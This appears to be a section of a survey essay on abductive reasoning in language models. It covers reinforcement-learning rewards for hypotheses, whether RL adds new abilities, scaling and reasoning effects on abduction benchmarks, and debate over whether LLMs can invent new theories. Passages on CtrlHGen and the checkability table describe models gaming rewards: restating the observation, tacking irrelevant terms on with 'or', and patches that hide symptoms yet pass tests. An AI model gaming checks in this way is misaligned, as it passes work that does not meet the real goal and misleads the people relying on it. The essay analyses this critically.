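Reinforcement learning can reward a hypothesis for how well it recovers the facts it should explain. Salimi and colleagues describe an early example, RLF-KG, which works on knowledge graphs. The observation is a set of things, such as three diseases, and the hypothesis is a logical description of what they have in common. Software finds everything in the graph that fits the description and compares the results with the observation.

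RLF-KG's reward was the Jaccard score, the number of things in both sets divided by the number in either. Gao and colleagues found this too strict because a small mistake in a hypothesis can sharply lower the score. Their system, CtrlHGen, adds two more lenient measures. Dice is twice the number of shared things divided by the combined size of the two sets, and Overlap is the number of shared things divided by the size of the smaller set. CtrlHGen also rewards hypotheses that follow a user's instructions, for example to mention a particular relation.

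In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the observation is lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome. Their table scores three hypotheses on an imaginary graph of 1,000 diseases, in which hydroxychloroquine treats the three observed diseases as well as malaria and rheumatoid arthritis.

| Hypothesis | Diseases that fit it | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine treats it | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
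| It is a disease | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 1 |
| It is lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome or Sjögren's syndrome | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last hypothesis earns the maximum reward by repeating the observation. The first is informative about the diseases but loses points because it also covers two other diseases. A reward based on overlap alone would not even penalize "it is a disease".

CtrlHGen blocks the crudest version of this trick by allowing only 13 logical patterns, which leave no room for a long list, but a milder version got through. Gao and colleagues told the model to include the BAFTA Award for Best Sound in a hypothesis about things that seemed to have nothing to do with it. The model attached the award with an "or", so the rest of the hypothesis could still explain those things on its own. The award adds nothing to the explanation, though they present the result as a success at following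 instructions. Penalizing longer hypotheses, as the minimum description length principle does, would discourage both tricks.

Reinforcement learning improved the system by its own measures. On a graph of relations between words, it raised the average Jaccard score from 71.5% to 77.0% and the share of hypotheses that followed instructions from 81.5% to 93.5%. On another graph, CtrlHGen, a small specialized model, scored 64.3%, while GPT-5 scored only 18.7%. Part of the difference is that the reward measures agreement with a particular database. Grok-3, for example, described a group of singers that included Justin Bieber as hip-hop artists, but the graph didn't list Bieber as one. The reward is still in use, since *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a hypothesis's quality by how similar its answers are to the observations.

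### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that gets more answers right after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be giving on the first try an answer that it used to give once in fifty tries. Repeated sampling can help distinguish the two, because the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many samples should rise only if it can reach answers that it couldn't reach before.

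Yue and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows one model's results on held-out competition mathematics.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy with 1 sample | Coverage with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

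Training nearly tripled accuracy but reduced coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given enough samples. On a contest with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 given enough samples, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Because many tries can produce a right answer by luck, Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest problems and found that the original model had usually produced at least one valid argument. They conclude that this training makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

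Such a change would help abduction when the cause is common and hurt it when the cause is rare. Suppose a model proposes a power fault in 2% of its answers about hot storerooms. Training on many mornings when the heater was the cause might cut that to 0.1%. The model would be right more often on a typical morning, but the chance that at least one of 256 samples proposes the power fault would drop from 99% to 23%.

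Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why hard problems teach so little. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

In practice, the formula adds a tiny number to the divisor to keep it from being zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the model produces the correct explanation only once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain no success.

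Later work has both supported and disputed Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy with one sample rose by 2.1 points, while coverage with 64 samples fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall is weak evidence because it would be only one problem on a 30-problem test. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites a finding that even rewards unrelated to correctness improved one mathematics model, which suggests that training can bring out an ability the model already has.

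However, a method called ProRL runs reinforcement learning for much longer. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the trained model could solve some problems that the original model hadn't solved even with extensive sampling. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model already had the component skills but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to other tasks.

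Cai and colleagues also found an increase in coverage. They located the problems at the edge of each model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average coverage with 256 samples rose by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models had failed all 256 times in 538 cases, and the new training made 226 of these solvable.

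The teacher's solutions may account for much of that gain, since the models with ordinary training didn't get them. The average of −0.5 also combines large gains and large losses. On one contest, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's coverage from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did. On another, it cut a Llama model's coverage from 53.3% to 36.7%. These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow or always expand what a model can do.

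*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a proposal that would reconcile the two sides, which is that reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are hard but still within reach. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' formula and seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Changing how a model explores can also bring more problems within reach. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), an agent writes down a short strategy before it acts, tries varied strategies in parallel and reflects on how earlier ones turned out. Agents trained this way learned tasks that had been too hard for the original model.

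For abduction, this means that reinforcement learning could plausibly teach a model new ways to combine causes it already knows. An explanation that needs a concept the model never produces would earn no reward, however long the training ran. But most of these experiments used mathematics and programming, so applying their results to abduction is an extrapolation.

### Whether training in deduction helps with abduction

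The shortage of good ways to check abduction would matter less if skill in easily checked subjects, such as mathematics and programming, carried over to explanation.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained small models on one form of inference at a time and tested them on others. All the training problems used abstract symbols so the models couldn't rely on facts about the world. For deduction, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. For induction, it continued a sequence of numbers. For abduction, it worked backward from a goal to the starting facts that would make it true. The small models learned from the written reasoning of two larger ones, and Cao and colleagues then tested them on realistic problems in ordinary language. The table gives the best accuracy for each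 kind of training.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, average | Llama, detective puzzles | Qwen, detective puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7% | 70.1% | 26.2% | 44.5% |
| Induction | 57.6% | 69.5% | – | – |
| Abduction | 56.8% | 69.3% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| All three | 56.1% | 69.0% | – | – |

Training in abduction gave the worst results on the detective puzzles, which are supposed to test abduction. On ART, the set of very short stories, Qwen scored 81.3% before training, 82.7% after training in abduction and 85.8% after training in induction. Cao and colleagues call this the "Abduction Paradox" and suggest that abduction is so hard to learn that models gain more from skills that transfer well. In one exception, training in abduction raised Llama from 72.0% to 81.7% at judging whether claims from Twitter and Wikipedia were true, a higher score than its teacher's.

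The models' training examples for abduction may also have been poor. One teacher model solved only 16% of the abduction problems, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove reasoning that led to wrong answers. The other solved 74%, but nearly 20,000 of its 44,000 attempts were empty or garbled. Poor examples can't be the whole explanation, because the best averages came from training on deduction examples from a teacher that solved only 33% of the deduction problems.

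The "deduction" training may also have exercised part of abduction. It involved finding values that satisfy a formula, which means searching for assumptions that can all be true together, and this is one of the two conditions in the logical definition of abduction. The experiment shows that practice on abstract, checkable problems can improve performance on stories with clues. But it only weakly supports any general ranking of the three forms of inference, because it used one kind of puzzle for each and the differences between the averages are small.

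### Which explanations are cheap to check

As He and Chen point out, a hypothesis is easier to check in code or formal logic than in ordinary language. *SARL* (2026) calls reinforcement learning's dependence on automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability". This bottleneck is much more severe for some explanatory tasks than for others, and even a check that is easy to run can pass a bad explanation.

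| Task | Check | What might pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rule behind some inputs and outputs | Run it on held-back cases | Another rule that agrees on those cases |
| Repair a software fault | Run the program's tests | A patch that hides the symptom |
| Diagnose a simulated machine or patient | Compare with the cause that the simulator used | A guess based on which causes are common |
| Diagnose a patient from old records | Compare with the recorded diagnosis | The original doctor's mistake |
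| Explain a new scientific anomaly | Do new experiments, which are often slow | A wrong theory that predicts the same results |

Simulators are probably the most promising of these for training. A developer could write a program that picks a hidden fault in a storeroom and generates the thermometer readings. The program would reward the model for naming the fault and subtract a little for each extra measurement. The model could practice on millions of storerooms, and it would have to choose useful tests as well as plausible explanations. If rare faults came up often enough, always blaming the heater would score badly. But the developer has to put every fault into the program, so the model would never earn a reward for thinking of a cause that the developer had missed.

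## What happens to abduction scores as models grow

If training teaches models even part of abduction, larger and newer models should score higher on tests of it. They usually do, but the gain varies by test from almost nothing to more than fourfold. Part of the gain disappears when small models can reason in writing before they answer.

### Larger models from the same family

The effect of size is easiest to see within one developer's family of models, because their training tends to be otherwise similar. For their survey, Salimi and colleagues gave eleven models problems from nine datasets and asked for answers without written reasoning. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. For UNcommonsense, the score is how often a judge model chose the tested model's explanation over a reference explanation.

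| Test | Task | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Choose which of two events links two others | 65.8 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | Choose the likelier of two causes | 78.6 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| True Detective | Choose the answer to a long mystery | 21.9 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR | Choose the murderer in a short mystery | 54.8 | 62.8 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |
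| DDXPlus | Rank listed diagnoses, with the right one first | 41.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 79.8 | – |
| DDXPlus | Write three diagnoses, including the right one | 32.0 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 63.0 | – |
| AbductionRules | Write the one missing fact that makes a query provable | 20.0 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 99.6 | – |
| NeuLR | Write the one missing fact that makes a target provable | 10.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 70.8 | – |
| ProofWriter | Write every single fact that would make a query provable | 0.0 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 21.5 | – |
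| UNcommonsense | Explain an unlikely outcome | 6.5 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 61.5 | – |

The larger Qwen2.5 model has 24 times as many parameters as the smaller one. It scored 83.6% on ART, compared with 65.8% for the smaller model. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 67% and 32%, a wider gap than between the raw scores. On NeuLR, the larger model scored 43.2% and the smaller one scored 10.0%.

On True Detective, the score rose only from 21.9% to 27.2%. Guessing among four suspects would score 25%, and with 191 stories, luck alone could easily produce either result. So these models apparently couldn't solve the mysteries at either size when they had to answer immediately. A likely reason is that a network does a fixed amount of computation before each token, so a model that has to name the culprit right away can't work through the clues one by one.

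How steep a gain looks also depends on the scoring method. NeuLR gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The same two models score 61.7% and 79.9% when scored by how closely the characters in their answers match those in the correct fact.

Salimi and colleagues found a similar upward trend in AbductionBench. When models answered directly, the average score rose with size from 36.6% to 41.4% to 55.4% in the Gemma 4 family, and from 25.4% to 38.9% to 51.1% in the Qwen 3.5 family. The smallest model in each family has about 2 billion parameters and the largest about 30 billion.

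Size helped particularly when several explanations could be right. The smallest Qwen model scored 28 points lower in this format than when it had to pick exactly one explanation, the middle model 7 points lower and the largest 4. But some tasks did not follow the average trend. In one, the model questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The smallest Gemma model scored 44% on this task, the middle one 36% and the largest 26%. With only 50 patients, the reversal might be due to chance, but there is no sign that size helped.

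### Newer models

GPT-5.4 (2026) scored higher than GPT-4o (2024) on some tasks but not others. The ART score didn't change and the e-CARE score barely did. The largest gains came on tasks where the model writes its own explanation, such as NeuLR (52.4% to 70.8%) and UNcommonsense (33.0% to 61.5%). The MuSR score fell from 68.0% to 60.8%, though a drop of that size in 250 stories could be chance.

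UNcommonsense gives the model an ordinary story with an unexpected ending and asks it to explain the ending. In one example, Lilly takes a homemade cake to her boyfriend's barbecue, and the couple then watch fireworks and buy donuts, but she has a terrible date. The example answer is that her boyfriend kept saying the donuts were better than her cake. GPT-5.4's gain here is the most encouraging in the survey, since the obvious continuation of the story is wrong. But the gain is based on preference judgments from another model, Gemini 3 Flash.

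Whether scores rise or fall can depend on how the answers are scored. GPT-5.4's written explanations for ART scored 19.7 on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answers, below GPT-4o's 23.2. But the judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to human ones 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o's.

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) scores answers with a program instead of judges. Each problem has a general rule and several small invented worlds in which some objects break it. In everyday terms, the rule might be that birds fly, and the worlds might be islands where a few birds don't. The model has to write one description of the exceptions that works on every island, such as "birds with webbed feet", without naming individual birds. The program checks that the rule holds for every bird outside the description and counts the exceptions. Calling every bird an exception would pass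 the check, so the score also includes how many exceptions the description adds beyond the minimum.

Batzoglou also tried each description on fresh worlds that the model hadn't seen. Length is the number of symbols in the formula, roughly speaking.

| Model | Works on the given worlds | Works on fresh worlds | Average length | Extra exceptions per given world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 6.9 | 3.04 |
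| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 22.0 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9% | 49.6% | 16.6 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 | 1.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 | 1.51 |

GPT-5.4 scores far higher than GPT-4o on the given worlds, but only about six points higher on fresh ones, where it does far worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. It minimized exceptions on the given worlds by writing very long formulas that pieced together special cases, and most of these formulas failed on fresh worlds. This may be partly because models were told to minimize exceptions first and prefer short formulas only as a tie-breaker, although they were also told that the formula would face new worlds. Gemini 3.1 improved on Gemini 3 on both given and fresh worlds while writing shorter formulas, which is better evidence of progress in finding explanations.

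Much of the jump from 19.8% to 92.2% could come from inference compute. Batzoglou let reasoning models use up to 64,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, answered directly.

There seem to be no published abduction scores for the flagship models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. AbductionBench, from November 2026, only tests models up to GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Flagship models might do much better, but nobody can predict by how much from the trends above.

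### More reinforcement learning

Little evidence isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The closest to a clean comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 by training it to get checkable answers right. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave both models the same 160 ART problems and also asked V3 to think step by step. V3 got 83.8% right and R1 got 89.4%, a difference of nine problems that could be due to chance.

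Sun and Saparov likewise found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only moderately improved performance on their problems about invented categories. One would expect a modest gain if training on mathematics and code carries over only partly to explanation. But neither result is strong evidence about the effect of training that rewards good explanations directly.

### More computation while answering

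In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues tested models twice on the problems that give all their evidence at the start, once asking for a direct answer and once asking the model to reason in writing first. The effect of reasoning first depended strongly on the task, as two of the datasets show.

| Model | NeuLR, direct | NeuLR, with reasoning | UNcommonsense, direct | UNcommonsense, with reasoning |
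|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 3.3% | 37.3% | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.7% | 66.7% | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.0% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7% | 64.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% |

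Finding the missing fact in a NeuLR problem requires chaining several premises, and writing the chain down helped every model but one. It also nearly erased the effect of size above 4 billion parameters. The two larger Qwen models were 39 points apart when they answered directly and about equal when they wrote out their reasoning. So, at least on this test, much of what looks like better abduction in larger models is the ability to chain premises without writing them down. The same is probably true of the rise from 10.0% to 43.2% in the survey, where every model had to answer directly.

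The exact figures warrant some caution because the Qwen models, especially the small ones, often failed to follow the format for written reasoning, and their scores cover only the attempts they completed. The strongest models may also have reasoned internally when asked for a direct answer, which would explain why written reasoning helped them so little.

Written reasoning helped with diagnosis from case reports too, raising the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 23.3% to 42.7%. But on UNcommonsense, it lowered seven of the eight scores and left the other unchanged. It also lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score for proposing mechanisms in materials science from 76.7% to 64.7%.

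Scores may fall because models reason themselves into abandoning a good first idea, or because they arrive at equally good explanations that don't match the reference. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 2.7% for Gemma 4 E4B on a set of formal problems, may be partly due to wording, because that dataset accepts only an exact match.

### Whether long reasoning causes the errors

In AbductionBench, longer written answers were more often wrong. On short problems, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. On long problems, it scored 27.5% with direct answers, 85.8% with three or four steps and 33.3% with eight, although few problems fell into this group.

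The lower accuracy of longer answers doesn't show that the extra steps did harm, since hard problems could cause both long answers and wrong ones. Suppose a model writes three steps on easy problems and gets 90% right, and eight steps on hard ones and gets 50% right. If it would have got only 35% of the hard ones right in three steps, the extra steps helped.

Arthur found evidence for this explanation. In an experiment with 120 people, reasoning models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, even after adjusting for the length of the problem, so long reasoning is partly a sign of difficulty. The correlations for the seven models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

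Arthur also changed the amount of reasoning directly, by running GPT-OSS-20B at low and then high effort. On the hardest third of the problems for people, accuracy rose from 53.8% (28 right answers) to 69.2% (36). Over all 160 problems it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. This is a small experiment with one model, but it deserves more weight than the correlation in AbductionBench because the problems were identical in both conditions.

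Reasoning can still lower a model's score. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave models transcripts of games such as chess and poker with secret extra rules, and asked them to work out the rules. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The researchers call this induction, though finding a hidden rule behind odd moves is close to what others call abduction.

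They explain the result with a formula for how the error in a model's belief changes at each step:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise.

Here α runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the step's question is aimed at the answer, while γ runs from 0 to 1 and is the weight the model gives to what it finds. A well-aimed step shrinks the error, a misleading one enlarges it, and every step adds some noise. Jin and colleagues conclude that the average error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. In this formula, that requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones or to count for more, because the average squared error moves in only one direction if all steps are equally well aimed, noisy and weighted. Later steps may well differ in this way when a model rambles, but the formula alone doesn't show that they must.

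The models also differ in size. The experiment used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Some of the gap that Jin and colleagues attribute to reasoning could come from this difference.

### Comparing abduction with deduction and induction

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier papers. The median accuracy was 79.96% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These figures are not enough to rank the three by difficulty for language models.

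Each form of inference had its own datasets, with different formats and different odds of guessing correctly. The abduction results combine tasks where the model chooses between two sentences with tasks where it writes one. The papers also covered different models, from the small T5 to GPT-4o, and different methods, including fine-tuning on examples. A median of these mixed results changes when someone adds another easy dataset.

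GPT-5.4's abduction score depends heavily on the dataset. Three of the tests in the survey's own experiments ask for missing facts that would complete a proof. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, 70.8% on NeuLR and 21.5% on ProofWriter, a range twice as wide as the gap between the medians for deduction and abduction. ProofWriter is harder partly because the model has to list every fact that would work and gets no credit for an incomplete list. With partial credit, it scores 61.6%.

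Matched problems allow a better comparison. Abe and colleagues built abductive and deductive versions of the same kind of syllogism and tested the same models on both. The models generally did worse on the abductive versions. This supports the top half of the pooled ranking for simple, formal problems and older models, but it doesn't show whether induction is harder than abduction.

### What else can change a score

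A flat score may mean only that models are already close to the highest score a test allows. Salimi and colleagues report 87.2% on ART for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 94.0% in AbductionBench, so higher scores are possible, but there is little left to gain. Some of the remaining problems may have doubtful answers. On the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, Arthur's human participants were right only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

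The human baseline also varies between studies. It is 91.4% in the survey, but Arthur's participants, who were told to be quick as well as accurate, averaged 78.8%. All eight models in that experiment scored higher.

Scores can saturate without showing that a model found the pattern in the data. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tests whether models can repair small theories built from biological records. Two of the six models tested solved all 336 problems, but so did simple programs that look for any repair that passes the checks. If a theory says that birds fly and one penguin doesn't, exempting only that penguin is enough to pass, even though the theory will be wrong about the next penguin.

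The other four models failed 1,054 times between them. Of these failures, 652 broke the required format, 366 ran past the token limit, and only 36 were complete, correctly formatted answers that failed to repair the theory. A new model could score far higher on such a test just by following the format and staying within the token limit.

Contamination can raise scores too. ART and its answers have been public since about 2020, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, so scores could rise with size even if models got no better at explaining things. Arthur argues that memorization can't be the main explanation, because a model that had simply learned the answers wouldn't have trouble with the same problems as people. This is a fair argument against wholesale memorization, but, as Arthur accepts, it doesn't rule out that models had seen some of the problems.

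*ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models reconstruct the arguments in 70 scientific articles and label each step as deduction, induction or abduction. GPT-4o got 15.8% of the steps right, and the later reasoning model o3 got 35.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5% normally and 41.4% with extra thinking. However, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also two of the three judges. The panel's verdicts matched human ones more than 88% of the time, and the third judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 28.8%, so being a judge didn't guarantee a high score. Still, some of the apparent improvement over GPT-4o could be due to the judges favoring arguments like their own.

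Finally, models of different sizes often differ in their training data. In the survey, Qwen3 8B scored 34.5% on True Detective, while Qwen2.5 72B, an older model nine times as large, scored 27.2%. Better training text, more reinforcement learning, or Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode (if it was on) could explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than Llama 3.3 70B but scored lower on ART, 82.0% to 85.2%.

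## The argument that language models cannot form new explanatory theories

Most tests of abduction ask for an explanation made of familiar parts, such as a disease, a culprit or a missing fact. Better scores on them don't show whether a model could form a theory that needs a new idea. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models can't form such a theory. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted his essay as a position paper, a category for arguments. His example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's.

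### The argument and the elevator

In a letter to a friend, Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory), deduces what follows from them and compares the results with experience. Zahavy identifies the jump with abduction and argues roughly as follows:

1. The data didn't force anyone to adopt general relativity, because Newton's theory had almost no error left to reduce.
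2. Nobody could have deduced the axioms of general relativity, because axioms are where deductions start.
3. Einstein reached them by imagining a physical experience.
4. Language models manipulate words and symbols and have no such experience.
5. Therefore language models can't make the jump to a theory of this kind.

In the imagined experience, a physicist is in a sealed elevator in deep space that is pulled upward with a steady acceleration. The physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather. No force acts on them, so they keep the speed they had, and the floor catches up with both at the same moment. To the physicist, they seem to fall side by side. The same would happen in an elevator standing on Earth with the air pumped out, since gravity gives every object the same acceleration. Einstein concluded that the physicist can't tell the two situations apart because they don't differ within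 a small region, a conclusion known as the equivalence principle.

The principle leads to new predictions. A ray of light that crosses the accelerating elevator hits the far wall slightly nearer the floor, because the elevator speeds up while the light is crossing. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. Astronomers confirmed the bending in 1919, years after Einstein predicted it.

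According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does. He argues that they can't do "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause by acting on a mental model of the world, before any words for that cause exist. But he thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's in weak gravity.

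Zahavy proposes an interactive world model as a remedy, which would simulate an environment and let a user or program act in it. A video generator can show an apple falling because unsupported apples usually fall in its training videos. Google DeepMind's Genie also responds to actions, so a future version might let an AI cut the elevator's cable and observe the result.

### Whether there was anything to explain

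Newton's physics uses mass in two ways. Gravitational mass, *m*_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and inertial mass, *m*_i, determines how strongly the object resists acceleration. If the local strength of gravity is *g*, an object falls with acceleration

*a* = (*m*_g / *m*_i) × *g*.

All objects fall alike only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all of them. By Einstein's time, experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory fits that result but does not explain it, and Einstein called it an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law". Most physicists no longer found it peculiar. In Peirce's terms, Einstein was surprised by a fact that they had learned to expect from their background theory.

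Mercury's orbit drifted slightly in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Leverrier, who had predicted Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. This was a reasonable abduction, since the same idea had worked before, but Vulcan didn't exist. Mercury's orbit later helped Einstein choose between versions of his own theory. By the summer of 1915 he knew that the 1913 version gave the wrong drift, and that November he found that his revised equations gave the right one.

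The third puzzle was that Newton's theory of gravity contradicted special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy grants that a model searching the scientific literature might notice such a conflict, much as software flags buggy code, but points out that noticing a conflict is different from resolving it.

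Newton's theory made predictions with little error but left much unexplained. The lack of error would stop a system that learns only by fitting planetary measurements more closely from improving on the theory, but not necessarily one that looks for unexplained coincidences and contradictions. Language models also learn by reducing prediction error, but they do so on text that includes physicists' arguments about what their theories leave unexplained.

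### Compression as a theory of discovery

Zahavy argues against a view he attributes to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a search for shorter descriptions of the data. In the form of the minimum description length principle, this view would have given little reason at first to prefer Einstein's explanation of why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Recording the ratio of the two masses separately for each material, to nine decimal places, would take about 30 bits per material (log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9). The rule "the ratio is always 1" saves nearly all of those bits, but Newton's followers already had that rule. The equivalence principle makes the rule unnecessary, which saves only one short sentence, while the mathematics of curved spacetime adds many pages.

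A system that compressed only the measurements available in 1907 would therefore probably have kept Newton's theory. The comparison changes if the description also has to cover special relativity, because Newton's gravity contradicts it and one of the two has to be revised.

Zahavy anticipates the reply that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data. He answers that the simplicity of general relativity became apparent only afterwards. Einstein's work towards it included abandoned mathematics and, in 1913, ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. A system looking for shorter descriptions might have added a planet instead. This is a strong objection to a search that accepts only steps that shorten the description. It is much weaker against a search that temporarily allows longer theories, and it is not an objection to using description length to judge the finished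 theories.

Compression has limits even as a way of judging theories. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, mentions J. J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge dotted with electrons, which was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but was wrong. Software called AI Feynman, which looks for the simplest equation behind a set of numbers, recovered all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where earlier software had found 71. But the researchers gave it clean data and had already chosen the variables, which is often the hard part.

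### What the imagined experience contributed

The lesson of Einstein's elevator thought experiment can be stated without imagining any sensation. Relative to a floor that accelerates upward at *a*, every free object accelerates downward at *a*, whatever its mass. Under gravity, every object accelerates downward at *g* if inertial and gravitational mass are equal. It is easy to see that the motions match when *a* equals *g*, but harder to treat the match as an identity when it could be a coincidence. Einstein's sense of what falling feels like may well have helped him take that step, and he said that words played no part in his thinking. His recollections are good evidence of how he found the idea, but they can't show that it was the only way.

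Axioms also depend on where a theorist starts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarizes a blog post in which Zheng-Xin Yong answered Zahavy with Feynman's later route to the equations of general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, assumed that a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity, and deduced most of the rest. This shows that a physicist can reach general relativity without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. It is weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the theory that way, because Feynman already knew which equations he was aiming for and the particle was itself a hypothesis.

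Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy only in units of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. High-frequency units are then too large for the available heat to excite often, so the total energy stays finite. This account simplifies the history. Planck already had a formula that fitted new measurements and was looking for a way to derive it, and physicists started to call the infinity a "catastrophe" only about a decade later. Still, he seems to have introduced a new physical assumption without imagining any bodily experience, so the example counts against Zahavy.

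Balani and Panda think language models can't form new explanatory theories. In their view, doing so requires a physical penalty that grows with a system's errors, and a language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. They prove that the spread of a fixed model's next-token probabilities depends only on its parameters, its temperature setting and the preceding text, and infer that the spread can't depend on whether a problem is familiar. That doesn't follow, because whether a problem is familiar depends on the text and on what the model has learned. They also cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones while the spread barely changed. This is evidence that the model didn't detect its own difficulty, but it doesn't show that a physical penalty would fix that.

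Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that embodiment is one way to find hypotheses but not a necessary one. He describes a July 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 was given a diagram of a theory about the lasting effects of gravitational waves and told to search the web for similar-looking images. It found that astronomers draw the same kind of picture when they map mass from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and proposed that the two fields use the same mathematical structure. The algebra supported this, since the structures in both fields multiply patterns on a sphere by (ℓ−1)ℓ(ℓ+1)(ℓ+2), up to a constant factor, where ℓ measures how fine the pattern is.

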